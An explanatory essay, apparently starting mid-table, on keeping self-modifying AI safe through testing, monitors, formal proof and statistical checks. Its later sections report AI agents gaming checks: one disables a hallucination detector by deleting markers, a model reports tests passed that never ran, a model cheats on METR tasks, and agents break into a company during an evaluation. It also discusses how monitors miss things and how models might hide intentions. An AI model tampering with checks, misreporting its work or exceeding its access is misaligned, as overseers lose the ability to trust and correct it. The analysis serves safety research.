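| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

Before any tests, the assessor can't rule out a replacement that always fails, and that possibility accounts for nearly all of the 11.1%. A few tests make it unlikely, and the old evidence then quickly becomes useful. But further testing can't bring the figure below 0.1% unless the assessor has reason to think that the old system's failure rate was lower than 1 in 1,000.

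The argument depends on where the 90% confidence comes from. Littlewood and colleagues suggest several sources, such as a repair to a known bug or an extra safety check added to an otherwise unchanged system, but they knew of no case in which practitioners had put a number on it. An engineer who reads the code of a self-editing agent's new search tool might have grounds for such confidence. It is hard to see what the grounds would be after retraining, which changes many of a model's weights at once.

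*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a record of which checks engineers ran on which versions of each component, so that when a component changes, the checks that depend on it count as out of date. If a robot gets new vision software, engineers would repeat the tests that involve seeing, but could keep the results for an unchanged limit on how hard its arm can push. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) says that tasks and scoring procedures can often be reused, but claims about a model's output need new evidence after a material change. If a model changes too quickly for anyone to gather that evidence, its intended use may be impractical.

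Developers also need fresh trials if they have used the test results to choose among versions, because some versions pass by luck. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) calls for either new evidence or a statistical correction in such cases.

### When the test is wrong

All these calculations assume that testers can recognise a failure. OpenAI checked this assumption for two widely used programming benchmarks and found that many of the tests were faulty.

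One was SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs that the Darwin Gödel Machine used to score its agents. A model sees a description of each fault but not the tests used to judge its repair. Experienced programmers had already screened the problems, with three reviewing each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a further audit of 138 of those problems. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests checked for a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't in the problem description, so many valid repairs failed. In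 another 18.8%, the tests required work that wasn't in the description.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately audited problems that models struggled with, and faulty tests are one reason models struggle. It amounts to about 82 problems, so the rate across all 500 would be 16% if the others were sound, but the audit didn't examine them.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the problem descriptions, evidently because they had been in its training data. A good score on such a problem is weak evidence of how the model will do on new software.

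OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, engineers working in groups of five put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Nobody reviewed the tasks that passed the filter as closely. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

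For safety, the worst kind of faulty test is one that accepts bad work. In SWE-bench Pro, some tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair could pass. This was the most common complaint among engineers for 9.4% of the tasks, and among agents for 4.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed 19.7%. If at least 27.4% of the tasks were broken, as the audit suggests, then at least 7.7% of all tasks were broken but still passed. Some of those passes may reflect incomplete work or lucky guesses about unstated requirements.

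These audits show that several rounds of expert review can leave many errors in place, even in tests for ordinary programming tasks where people broadly agree on what a good answer is. People writing tests for behaviour that no one had foreseen would presumably do worse. The figures don't measure how many of a company's own tests are wrong, because both benchmarks took their tests from open-source projects, where programmers had written them to check one particular repair, not every possible solution. Tests may also improve along with the systems, since OpenAI says that AI models now make flawed tests much easier to find.

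### How ordinary software stays usable

People use most software even though it falls far short of the standard for airliners. Developers repair faults found after release and accept that more will appear. A defender of ordinary debugging would say that AI systems can be managed in the same way, and that no web browser would meet a standard of near-certainty either.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, describes how developers might test AI agents that keep changing. They turn past failures into regression tests, which they run again whenever they change the model, its instructions, its memory or its tools. They then release the new version in stages. It may first run beside the old one without anyone using its answers, and then serve a small share of users. If failures rise above a set level, the developers go back to the old version. These checks slow down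 useful updates as well as harmful ones, so the survey recommends strict rules for tools that can do serious damage and looser ones for assistants that can only read.

These practices rely on different things:

| Practice | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Removes a fault after it appears | Faults that are frequent and visible |
| Regression tests | Catch a known fault if it comes back | Somebody having seen the fault, or knowing the right answer |
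| Staged release | Lets few users meet a new fault | Faults that are frequent and visible, and harm that is tolerable on a small scale |
| Return to an old version | Stops a new fault from causing more failures | Faults that are visible, and effects that are reversible |
| Runtime limits | Block an action before it happens | A forbidden action that the limit can recognise |

Suppose a new version handles 10,000 tasks during a staged release. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks will almost certainly show up, but one that occurs once in a million tasks has only a 1% chance of showing up. After full release, with 10 million tasks a day, the rarer fault will occur about ten times a day. If it makes the agent crash, the developers will hear about it on the first day and fix it. But they may not hear for months about a fault that sends a customer's medical records to a stranger, and fixing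 it won't get the records back.

Returning to an old version may also leave some effects of an update in place. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that memories, learned skills and files can preserve an update's influence after developers have deleted the code or input it came from. It cites a case in which hidden malicious instructions in an agent's skills survived the removal of their source. Developers therefore need to roll back everything the system has written for itself since the update, but they can't undo emails it has sent or changes it has made to other systems.

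Runtime limits are more promising for rare and irreversible failures, because they can work the first time. A rule that blocks deletion until a backup exists can protect files even if nobody has seen the agent delete the wrong one. Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple safety monitors that are as independent as possible of the main system. They also describe guidance for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need greater reliability must add other protection. By the 3/*n* rule, testers can support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for many systems.

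Adding layers helps most if they fail independently. If an agent attempts a harmful action once in 1,000 tasks and a monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of these attempts, harm gets through once in a million tasks. But if the monitor tends to miss the same actions that the agent gets wrong, the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two AI models trained on much the same text might also share blind spots, so a second model is a less dependable monitor than its test results suggest. A simple rule is less likely to share the agent's blind spots, but it can block only actions that somebody thought to forbid.

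The agent must also be unable to change or get around the limit. Testers can try many ways to do so, but not all of them. To cover every case, engineers need a mathematical proof, and it is much easier to prove something about a short, fixed rule than about the agent it restrains.

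## What proof can guarantee, and what it leaves out

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Suppose a program has to find the largest number in a list. Its specification is that the answer must be in the list and that no number in the list may be larger than the answer. The program takes the first number as the largest so far, then goes through the rest and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one.

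A proof covers lists of every length, not just the thousands that testers could try. It uses an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout the run. Here the invariant is that after *k* numbers, the best so far is the largest of those *k*. This is true after the first number. If it is true after *k* numbers, it is also true after *k* + 1, because the program keeps the larger of the old best and the new number. So at the end of the list, the best so far is the largest number in the list.

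The proof covers only what is in the specification. If the specification's author had left out the first part, a program that always returned the largest number the machine can store would also meet the specification.

A proof also relies on a description of the machine. Suppose the program compares two numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which can't hold anything above 2,147,483,647. Results that are too large wrap around to negative numbers. Subtracting −2 billion from 2 billion then gives about −295 million instead of 4 billion, and the program keeps the wrong number. A proof based on ordinary arithmetic would not reveal this fault.

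### A verified kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which controls which programs can use which parts of memory and which can send each other messages. Researchers in Australia finished the main proof of seL4 in 2009. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the original kernel at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was itself 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages.

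Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nearly half of the 20 went into general tools and methods, and the team estimated that it could verify a similar kernel in six person-years. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes how the proof connects an abstract specification to an executable one, and then to the C code. Early use and testing of the C code had uncovered 16 faults, and verification uncovered another 144.

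The researchers proved that the kernel follows its specification and never crashes or enters an endless loop. They assumed that the programs running on it might do anything, including attack it, so the proof still applies if one of them is an AI agent that nobody understands. If engineers set the permissions correctly, the kernel will keep the agent out of other programs' memory, but it can't check whether the agent should send an email that it has permission to send.

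The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the assembly code and the compiler were correct. Later work extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs. seL4's *Fact Sheet* now reports 1.3 million lines of proof and no violation of a verified property since 2009, although this is the project's own account.

The project accepts no change to the code without a valid proof. One simple feature took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Another changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions that the proof used throughout the kernel. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports similar trouble at Amazon Web Services, where small and seemingly unrelated edits could stop a proof from working.

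Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, also quotes a 1979 argument that verifying a modified program may be no easier than verifying the original. seL4 has done better than that, since even the laborious change took only about 17% of the original proof effort. But a proof that takes a year is still too slow for a system that rewrites itself every day.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

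Some people argue that verification can't work for advanced AI even in principle. They rely on a theorem published in 1953 by the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice. It concerns properties of a program's behaviour, which depend on what the program computes and not on how it is written. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has it.

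Both conditions matter. An algorithm can decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, because that is a property of the text. It can also decide a trivial property by always giving the same answer.

A perfect safety checker can't exist, because Turing showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. If someone had such a checker, they could find out whether any program P stops by writing a new program that runs P without access to any files and then deletes every file on the machine. The new program is unsafe exactly when P stops, so checking whether it is safe would also determine whether P stops.

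Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this argument to superintelligent AI, which they expected to be able to run any program, and concluded that nobody could ensure its safety. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge disagreed. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers don't have to judge every possible program, only the one they are building. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The response adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

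That last suggestion suits a self-modifying system less well, because it improves by writing and running new programs. But Rice's theorem only rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program. A checker that can also answer "don't know" could be right every time it approves a program, if its designers accept that it will reject some safe ones.

(Strictly, the theorem assumes unlimited memory. With finite memory, an algorithm could in principle examine every state the machine can reach. But 300 bits of memory already have about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.)

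### Successors that come with a proof

Designers can use such a checker on a system's successors. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, requires a program's supplier to include a proof that the program obeys the receiver's safety rules. The receiver runs a small checker on the proof and rejects the program if any step fails. Finding the proof may take months, but checking it is mechanical, and the receiver doesn't have to trust the supplier.

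A self-modifying system could submit its own successors in this way, much as the Gödel machine does with proofs of usefulness.

An agent that requires proof must again reject good changes if nobody can prove them safe. Suppose it proposes 1,000 changes, of which 100 are safe improvements, and it can prove the safety of only five of those. It rejects the 900 changes that aren't safe improvements, but also 95 that are. A competitor who relies on ordinary tests could adopt up to 20 times as many improvements, along with some of the harmful changes.

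Proofs are also much more practical for an agent's code than for its weights. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, says that even a small model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. An agent could perhaps prove that a new search tool never deletes a file. But if it retrained the model that decides when to use the tool, it would have little hope of proving the same about that model. Designers would instead need verified code that limits what the model can do.

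### Trusting a successor's reasoning

Another difficulty arises if a successor also uses proofs to choose its actions. Suppose a system acts only when it can prove from a set of axioms, *T*, that an action is safe. Before it can build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, it needs a guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe, because it can't examine all the successor's future actions itself.

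In a 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why the system can't prove this. They called the problem the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. His theorem applies to any set of axioms that includes enough arithmetic:

If *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* proves *P*.

Suppose a system could prove a general guarantee that any action it proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. This is impossible if its axioms lead only to true conclusions, so such a system can't prove the guarantee.

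The system can still approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. A system that uses *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉₉, which can approve one that uses *T*₉₈. The 100th successor uses *T*₀, and the sequence has to stop there.

Researchers have found partial ways around this. Some constructions use an infinite descending series of theories, so there is always a next one. But a system that trusts its successors in this way may put off a task forever, because at each step it can prove that a later version will do it. Another approach, by Paul Christiano and others, replaces certainty with probability, which lets a system describe its own beliefs to within an arbitrarily small error, but not exactly.

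Designers can often avoid the obstacle, because it affects only guarantees that depend on the successor's own proofs being right. For example, a proof that the successor can't reach the network depends on what its code can do, not on whether its theorems are true. Designers who already trust the axioms can also keep a fixed checker outside the system and require a new proof for each risky action.

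Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, argues that the obstacle gets too much attention. Proofs can also fail because of human error, faulty software or a poor description of reality, so he treats the obstacle as one more reason proofs are never absolutely reliable. For AI that acts in the world, a poor description of reality is probably the bigger problem.

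### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general way to get safety guarantees for AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it won't.

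If the verifier can show that an AI's proposed output is safe, the proof doesn't have to explain the AI's weights, and the AI can remain a black box.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather and other drivers, and the specification would include traffic rules. Monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still held. If they didn't, a backup system would take over and keep to a smaller set of essential rules.

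A specification for a general-purpose AI is much harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the designers need a detailed model of the world just to state the rule. They could forbid only advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

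It is easier to prove that a system follows a narrower rule. As examples, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in certain places, and DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens.

The guarantee also depends on how accurate the world model is. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, an AI that is provably safe within the model will stay safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least

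(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

If *ε* is 1 in 1,000, this is about 90% for 100 steps, but only 37% for 1,000.

The critique *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. Its examples include the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and the critique cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

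Proofs about biology are even harder. According to the critique, researchers would have to simulate years of a new virus's effects on a human body to prove it harmless. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if a DNA synthesizer were proved safe, a buyer would have to inspect the machine to know that it matched the one in the proof.

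A reader of the critique objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested something narrower, a synthesizer that can't make certain pathogens. Engineers could probably build one by checking each order against a list of dangerous sequences, without simulating the human body. But the critique also quotes a more ambitious proposal from their paper, to limit the risk of any harmful use. A list can't do that, because it wouldn't catch a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to include.

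*Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that even with a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The first reply is fair, but the second is weaker. A model accurate enough to find one plan that works may not be accurate enough for a safety proof, which has to cover everything that could go wrong. The AI's model might also be encoded in weights that nobody can interpret.

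The progress Donaldson describes since then is in verifying software. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple's affiliation when the paper appeared, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. In May 2026, it called for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Donaldson and his collaborators recently started Keystone, one of the funded projects, to verify the software that runs a language model for many users at once. This software is a good target because its specification is exact. The model's next token, a word or piece of a word, is a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. A proof could show that the software computes this function correctly, but not that the resulting answer is harmless.

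### Statistics instead of proof

Developers who can't get a proof can still require strong evidence before they accept a change. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that freezes each proposed version, compares it with the current one on fresh examples, and adopts it only if a statistical test shows an improvement.

Errors can build up when the system repeats this many times. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting a useless change, a system that tries 100 useless changes will accept about five. Wu and colleagues therefore set a limit, *δ*, on the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. Each test uses up part of this allowance. Under one of their schedules, test number *k* may wrongly accept such a change with probability at most

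*α*ₖ = *δ*/(*k*(*k* + 1)).

With *δ* at 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many changes the system tries.

The 5% limit holds only if the test examples are a fair sample of the conditions the developers care about and the system installs exactly the version it tested. The system must also be unable to alter the tests, their data or the record of how much allowance remains, so the method allows self-modification only outside a protected area that contains the checks. If the measure of success or the conditions of use change, the developers need a new argument.

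The guarantee also limits only one kind of risk. Suppose a change helps an agent complete 1% more tasks but makes it delete a customer's database once in 100,000 tasks. If the measure includes only completed tasks, the change counts as an improvement. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't limit catastrophic losses. The 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure would apply to the deletions, but only if the testers knew to look for them.

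Small improvements need a great deal of evidence. For one of their tests, Wu and colleagues show that a real gain of *μ* has at least a 1 − *β* chance of acceptance if the number of comparisons is greater than

(2/*μ*²) × (√ln(1/*α*ₖ) + √ln(1/*β*))².

To have a 90% chance of accepting a gain of one percentage point, this test needs about 236,000 comparisons for the first change and 368,000 for the tenth, though other tests may need fewer. If the evidence from each test can never exceed some fixed strength, the shrinking allowance eventually becomes too strict, and the system will almost certainly accept only a finite number of changes, which is a serious limitation if improvement is meant to continue without end.

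In a small numerical experiment where the right answers were known, a system that adopted changes after a quick look accepted at least one bad change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The full method accepted none, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test for each change also accepted none and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the full method, so the experiment doesn't show that the overall limit was useful.

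Wu and colleagues also used the method to train an image classifier. The first change raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 fresh draws from a fixed set of images, and the system adopted it. The second change had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on the fresh draws, so the system rejected it. These two decisions show that the procedure runs, but they are far too few to test the 5% limit. Wu and colleagues now treat their earlier and longer training runs as exploratory, because the records weren't sufficient to count the accepted changes as certified improvements.

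### Proofs written by machines

Language models can now write proofs in the formal languages of Lean, Isabelle and other proof assistants, which check every step. If a model invents a false step, the checker will reject it, so nobody has to trust the model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code.

Donaldson spent years trying to make verification work on large programs and then turned mainly to random testing. He now thinks the leading models of late 2025 were a large, sudden improvement. With the help of AI, he quickly completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. He also sees growing evidence that models can repair proofs after the code changes. This ability matters most for self-modifying systems, because it could remove much of the work of verifying each new version.

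His account is a personal judgement and gives no figures for the savings. A small trial on seL4 was less encouraging. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that neither Gemini 3 Pro nor GPT-5.1 could prove a sample theorem from the project after about a minute of reasoning, though people had already proved it. The trial doesn't show what newer models could do with more time and feedback from the checker. By 2026, AI had clearly made some proofs much easier to write, but this evidence doesn't show that verifying another system like seL4 had become cheap or routine.

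AI may also help less with fully automatic verification, which often must handle an enormous number of possible states. Donaldson points out that a clever language model can't reduce that number.

Verification tools can have bugs too. Donaldson and his colleagues tested commercial tools that engineers use to check that two descriptions of a chip are equivalent. They found that they could make some of the tools "prove" false statements, and the makers have since fixed the faults.

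A perfect checker would still accept a valid proof about the wrong specification. Donaldson therefore thinks people should review and test specifications more carefully when AI writes the proofs. If the specification for the list program doesn't require the answer to be in the list, a better prover will only make it easier to verify a program that returns the wrong number.

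## When the search exploits the check

A program that always returns the largest number the machine can store may pass a check whose author forgot half of the specification. An engineer trying to write a correct program would be unlikely to submit that one, but a search that tries all sorts of programs and keeps whatever passes is much more likely to find it.

### Why selection weakens a check

Suppose a test has a flaw, and 1% of candidate programs score well because of it without doing the job. An engineer who picks one candidate at random and tests it once has a 1% chance of picking one of these. If a search tests *n* unrelated candidates, the chance that at least one of them benefits from the flaw is

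1 − 0.99^*n*,

which is 63% for 100 candidates and 99% for 500. The test is the same in both cases, but the search gives the flaw many more chances to matter.

Whether the search ends up with a bad program also depends on how many good ones it finds. If 1 candidate in 100 exploits the flaw and 1 in 1,000 does the job, a search over 500 will find, on average, five that exploit the flaw and 0.5 that work, so about ten in eleven high scorers are bad. If 20% of candidates do the job, fewer than one high scorer in twenty is bad. Flawed tests are therefore most dangerous on hard problems, where the search is more likely to find a program that exploits the flaw than one that solves the problem.

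In evolutionary search, candidates are also related, because high scorers become parents. If one program exploits a flaw in the check, its offspring can fill the next generation and exploit the same flaw, and later changes may make them better at it.

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means meeting the literal requirements of a score or check without doing what its designers wanted. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that could puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. The robot only has to keep doing what raised its score, without any intent to deceive.

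A similar point about measures in general is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Zhang and colleagues quote the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This rule of thumb has exceptions. A program that correctly checks whether spheres overlap remains a good measure however hard AlphaEvolve searches, because it tests exactly what the mathematicians want to know.

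### Cases from digital evolution

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures had traded stories about specification gaming for years before *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 surprising results from the field. In one, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims wanted creatures that could walk, so he scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

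Sometimes fixing one flaw in the scoring created another. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. The new winners still didn't jump. They were long poles with heavy blocks on top, and they scored nearly ten times better by toppling head first and swinging their feet into the air.

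GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, is the clearest parallel with ordinary debugging. It scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. In one experiment, researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score. In a third, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

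According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers eventually closed these loopholes and got properly repaired programs. They could do this because a person could easily see that an empty list was wrong.

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University was studying how digital organisms, small self-copying programs, cope with high mutation rates. He didn't want them to evolve faster copying, so whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

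Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test and copied themselves faster everywhere else. The organisms did not understand that they were being tested. The system had deleted mutants that copied themselves faster in the test, so any that did so only outside it could survive and take over.

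He then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but speeds still rose, because some organisms now performed only some of the time the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Repeating the test ten times would have caught almost all of these organisms, since only about 1 in 1,000 would pass every time. But an organism that performed the task 1% of the time would still pass all ten tests about 90% of the time, though it would gain less from the task.

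Ofria's final solution was to track copying speeds along each lineage in the normal environment and remove any organism that would otherwise copy itself faster than its ancestors. This check worked, but it was his third attempt, and it relied on watching the organisms in use. This approach is acceptable when the worst outcome is a spoiled experiment.

These stories show that people who know their own simulation well can still miss flaws that a fairly simple search will find. They don't show how often specification gaming happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising, and nobody submitted the searches that went as planned.

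### A detector that the agent disabled

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent case, coding agents edit their own code and a benchmark scores the results. Zhang and colleagues used it to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model behind the agents. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool's response without using the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

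To detect this, the researchers made the agent's code insert markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output. An agent could earn up to 1 point on a task for avoiding invented results, and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over three tasks.

In 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by making real progress, which included adding code that removed invented results from the model's text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find even though the model could still invent results.

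If the researchers had kept only the highest scorer, they would have kept the agent that disabled the detector and discarded the one that partly solved the problem. They noticed the tampering because they could examine the change, which was a few lines of code. The weakness was also avoidable. The check wasn't really outside the system, because the agent could edit the code that contained the markers. A record of tool use kept by separate software would have been harder to disable.

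### Cheating by current models

By 2026, specification gaming was affecting measurements of leading AI models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model raised its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

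The result depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours (95% range 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. Even the standard method has a problem, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

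METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse tendencies too. It would worry more if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This is the same problem that Ofria had when his organisms' copying speeds looked level in the test. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against a model's written reasoning. If developers penalised bad intentions whenever they appeared there, they could end up with models that have the same intentions and don't write them down. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

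Gaming a test can also involve actions outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

### Hidden and changing tests

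The simplest defence is to hide the test or keep changing it. Zhang and colleagues hid their detector's code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the code wasn't hidden. In another case described by Lehman and colleagues, neural networks were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so networks evolved that reversed their last choice and ignored what was in front of them. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

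A hidden test is most useful when developers use it once. Suppose they check the winner of a search with a second test, which has an unrelated flaw that also lets through 1% of bad candidates. A winner that exploited the first test will probably fail the second. But if the developers rerun the search after each failure and test the new winner, they are selecting on the second test too. After 100 bad winners, the chance that at least one has passed is back to 63%. Developers can avoid this by using a new test each time, but someone has to keep producing new tests.

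### Tests that evolve with the candidates

One way to produce fresh tests is to evolve them. The American computer scientist Daniel Hillis tried this on sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons. Each comparison takes the numbers at two positions in a sequence and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. A shorter list is better, as long as it sorts every possible input. For 16 numbers, the best network known in 1962 needed 65 comparisons, and by 1969 people had reduced this to 60.

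In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) first evolved sorting networks, 65,536 at a time, for up to 5,000 generations, scoring each by the share of sample inputs it sorted correctly. The best correct network he found had 65 comparisons. After a few generations, almost every surviving network passed most of the tests, so the tests gave little information about which networks were better. The population also tended to settle on a few imperfect designs and stop improving.

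He then added a second population, of sets of 10 to 20 test inputs. A network scored well if it sorted the inputs it was given, and a set of inputs scored well if the network failed to sort them. As soon as many networks shared a weakness, the inputs that exposed this weakness became more common, so no imperfect design could stay widespread for long. The best network now had 61 comparisons, one more than the human record. These runs showed no sign of getting stuck even after tens of thousands of generations.

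So checks don't have to be fixed in advance, and selection can strengthen them along with the candidates. But this example had two unusual advantages. Every evolved test had a definite right answer, because anyone can tell whether a list is in order. The final network could also be checked completely, because a network that sorts every row of zeros and ones will sort any numbers, and for 16 positions there are only 2^16, or 65,536, such rows. A search for tests of good judgement would have neither advantage. If a system failed one of those tests, the test might have exposed a fault or might just be a bad test.

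Evolved tests can also become so hard that every candidate fails, a problem researchers call disengagement. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes making the tests less severe, much as a parasite may do better if it doesn't kill its host. The paper reports promising results on sorting networks.

### Searching for repairs

Researchers can also use search to look for repairs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, including deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, and had a monitor approve the code. It then trained a small model for about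 30 minutes and received the model's scores.

The scoring made gaming harder. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks with a best possible score of 1, and a method's result on each was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score).

Going from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, gives 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of the results, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method with results of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 got 0 overall, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 0.33. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know that there was an additional, hidden benchmark.

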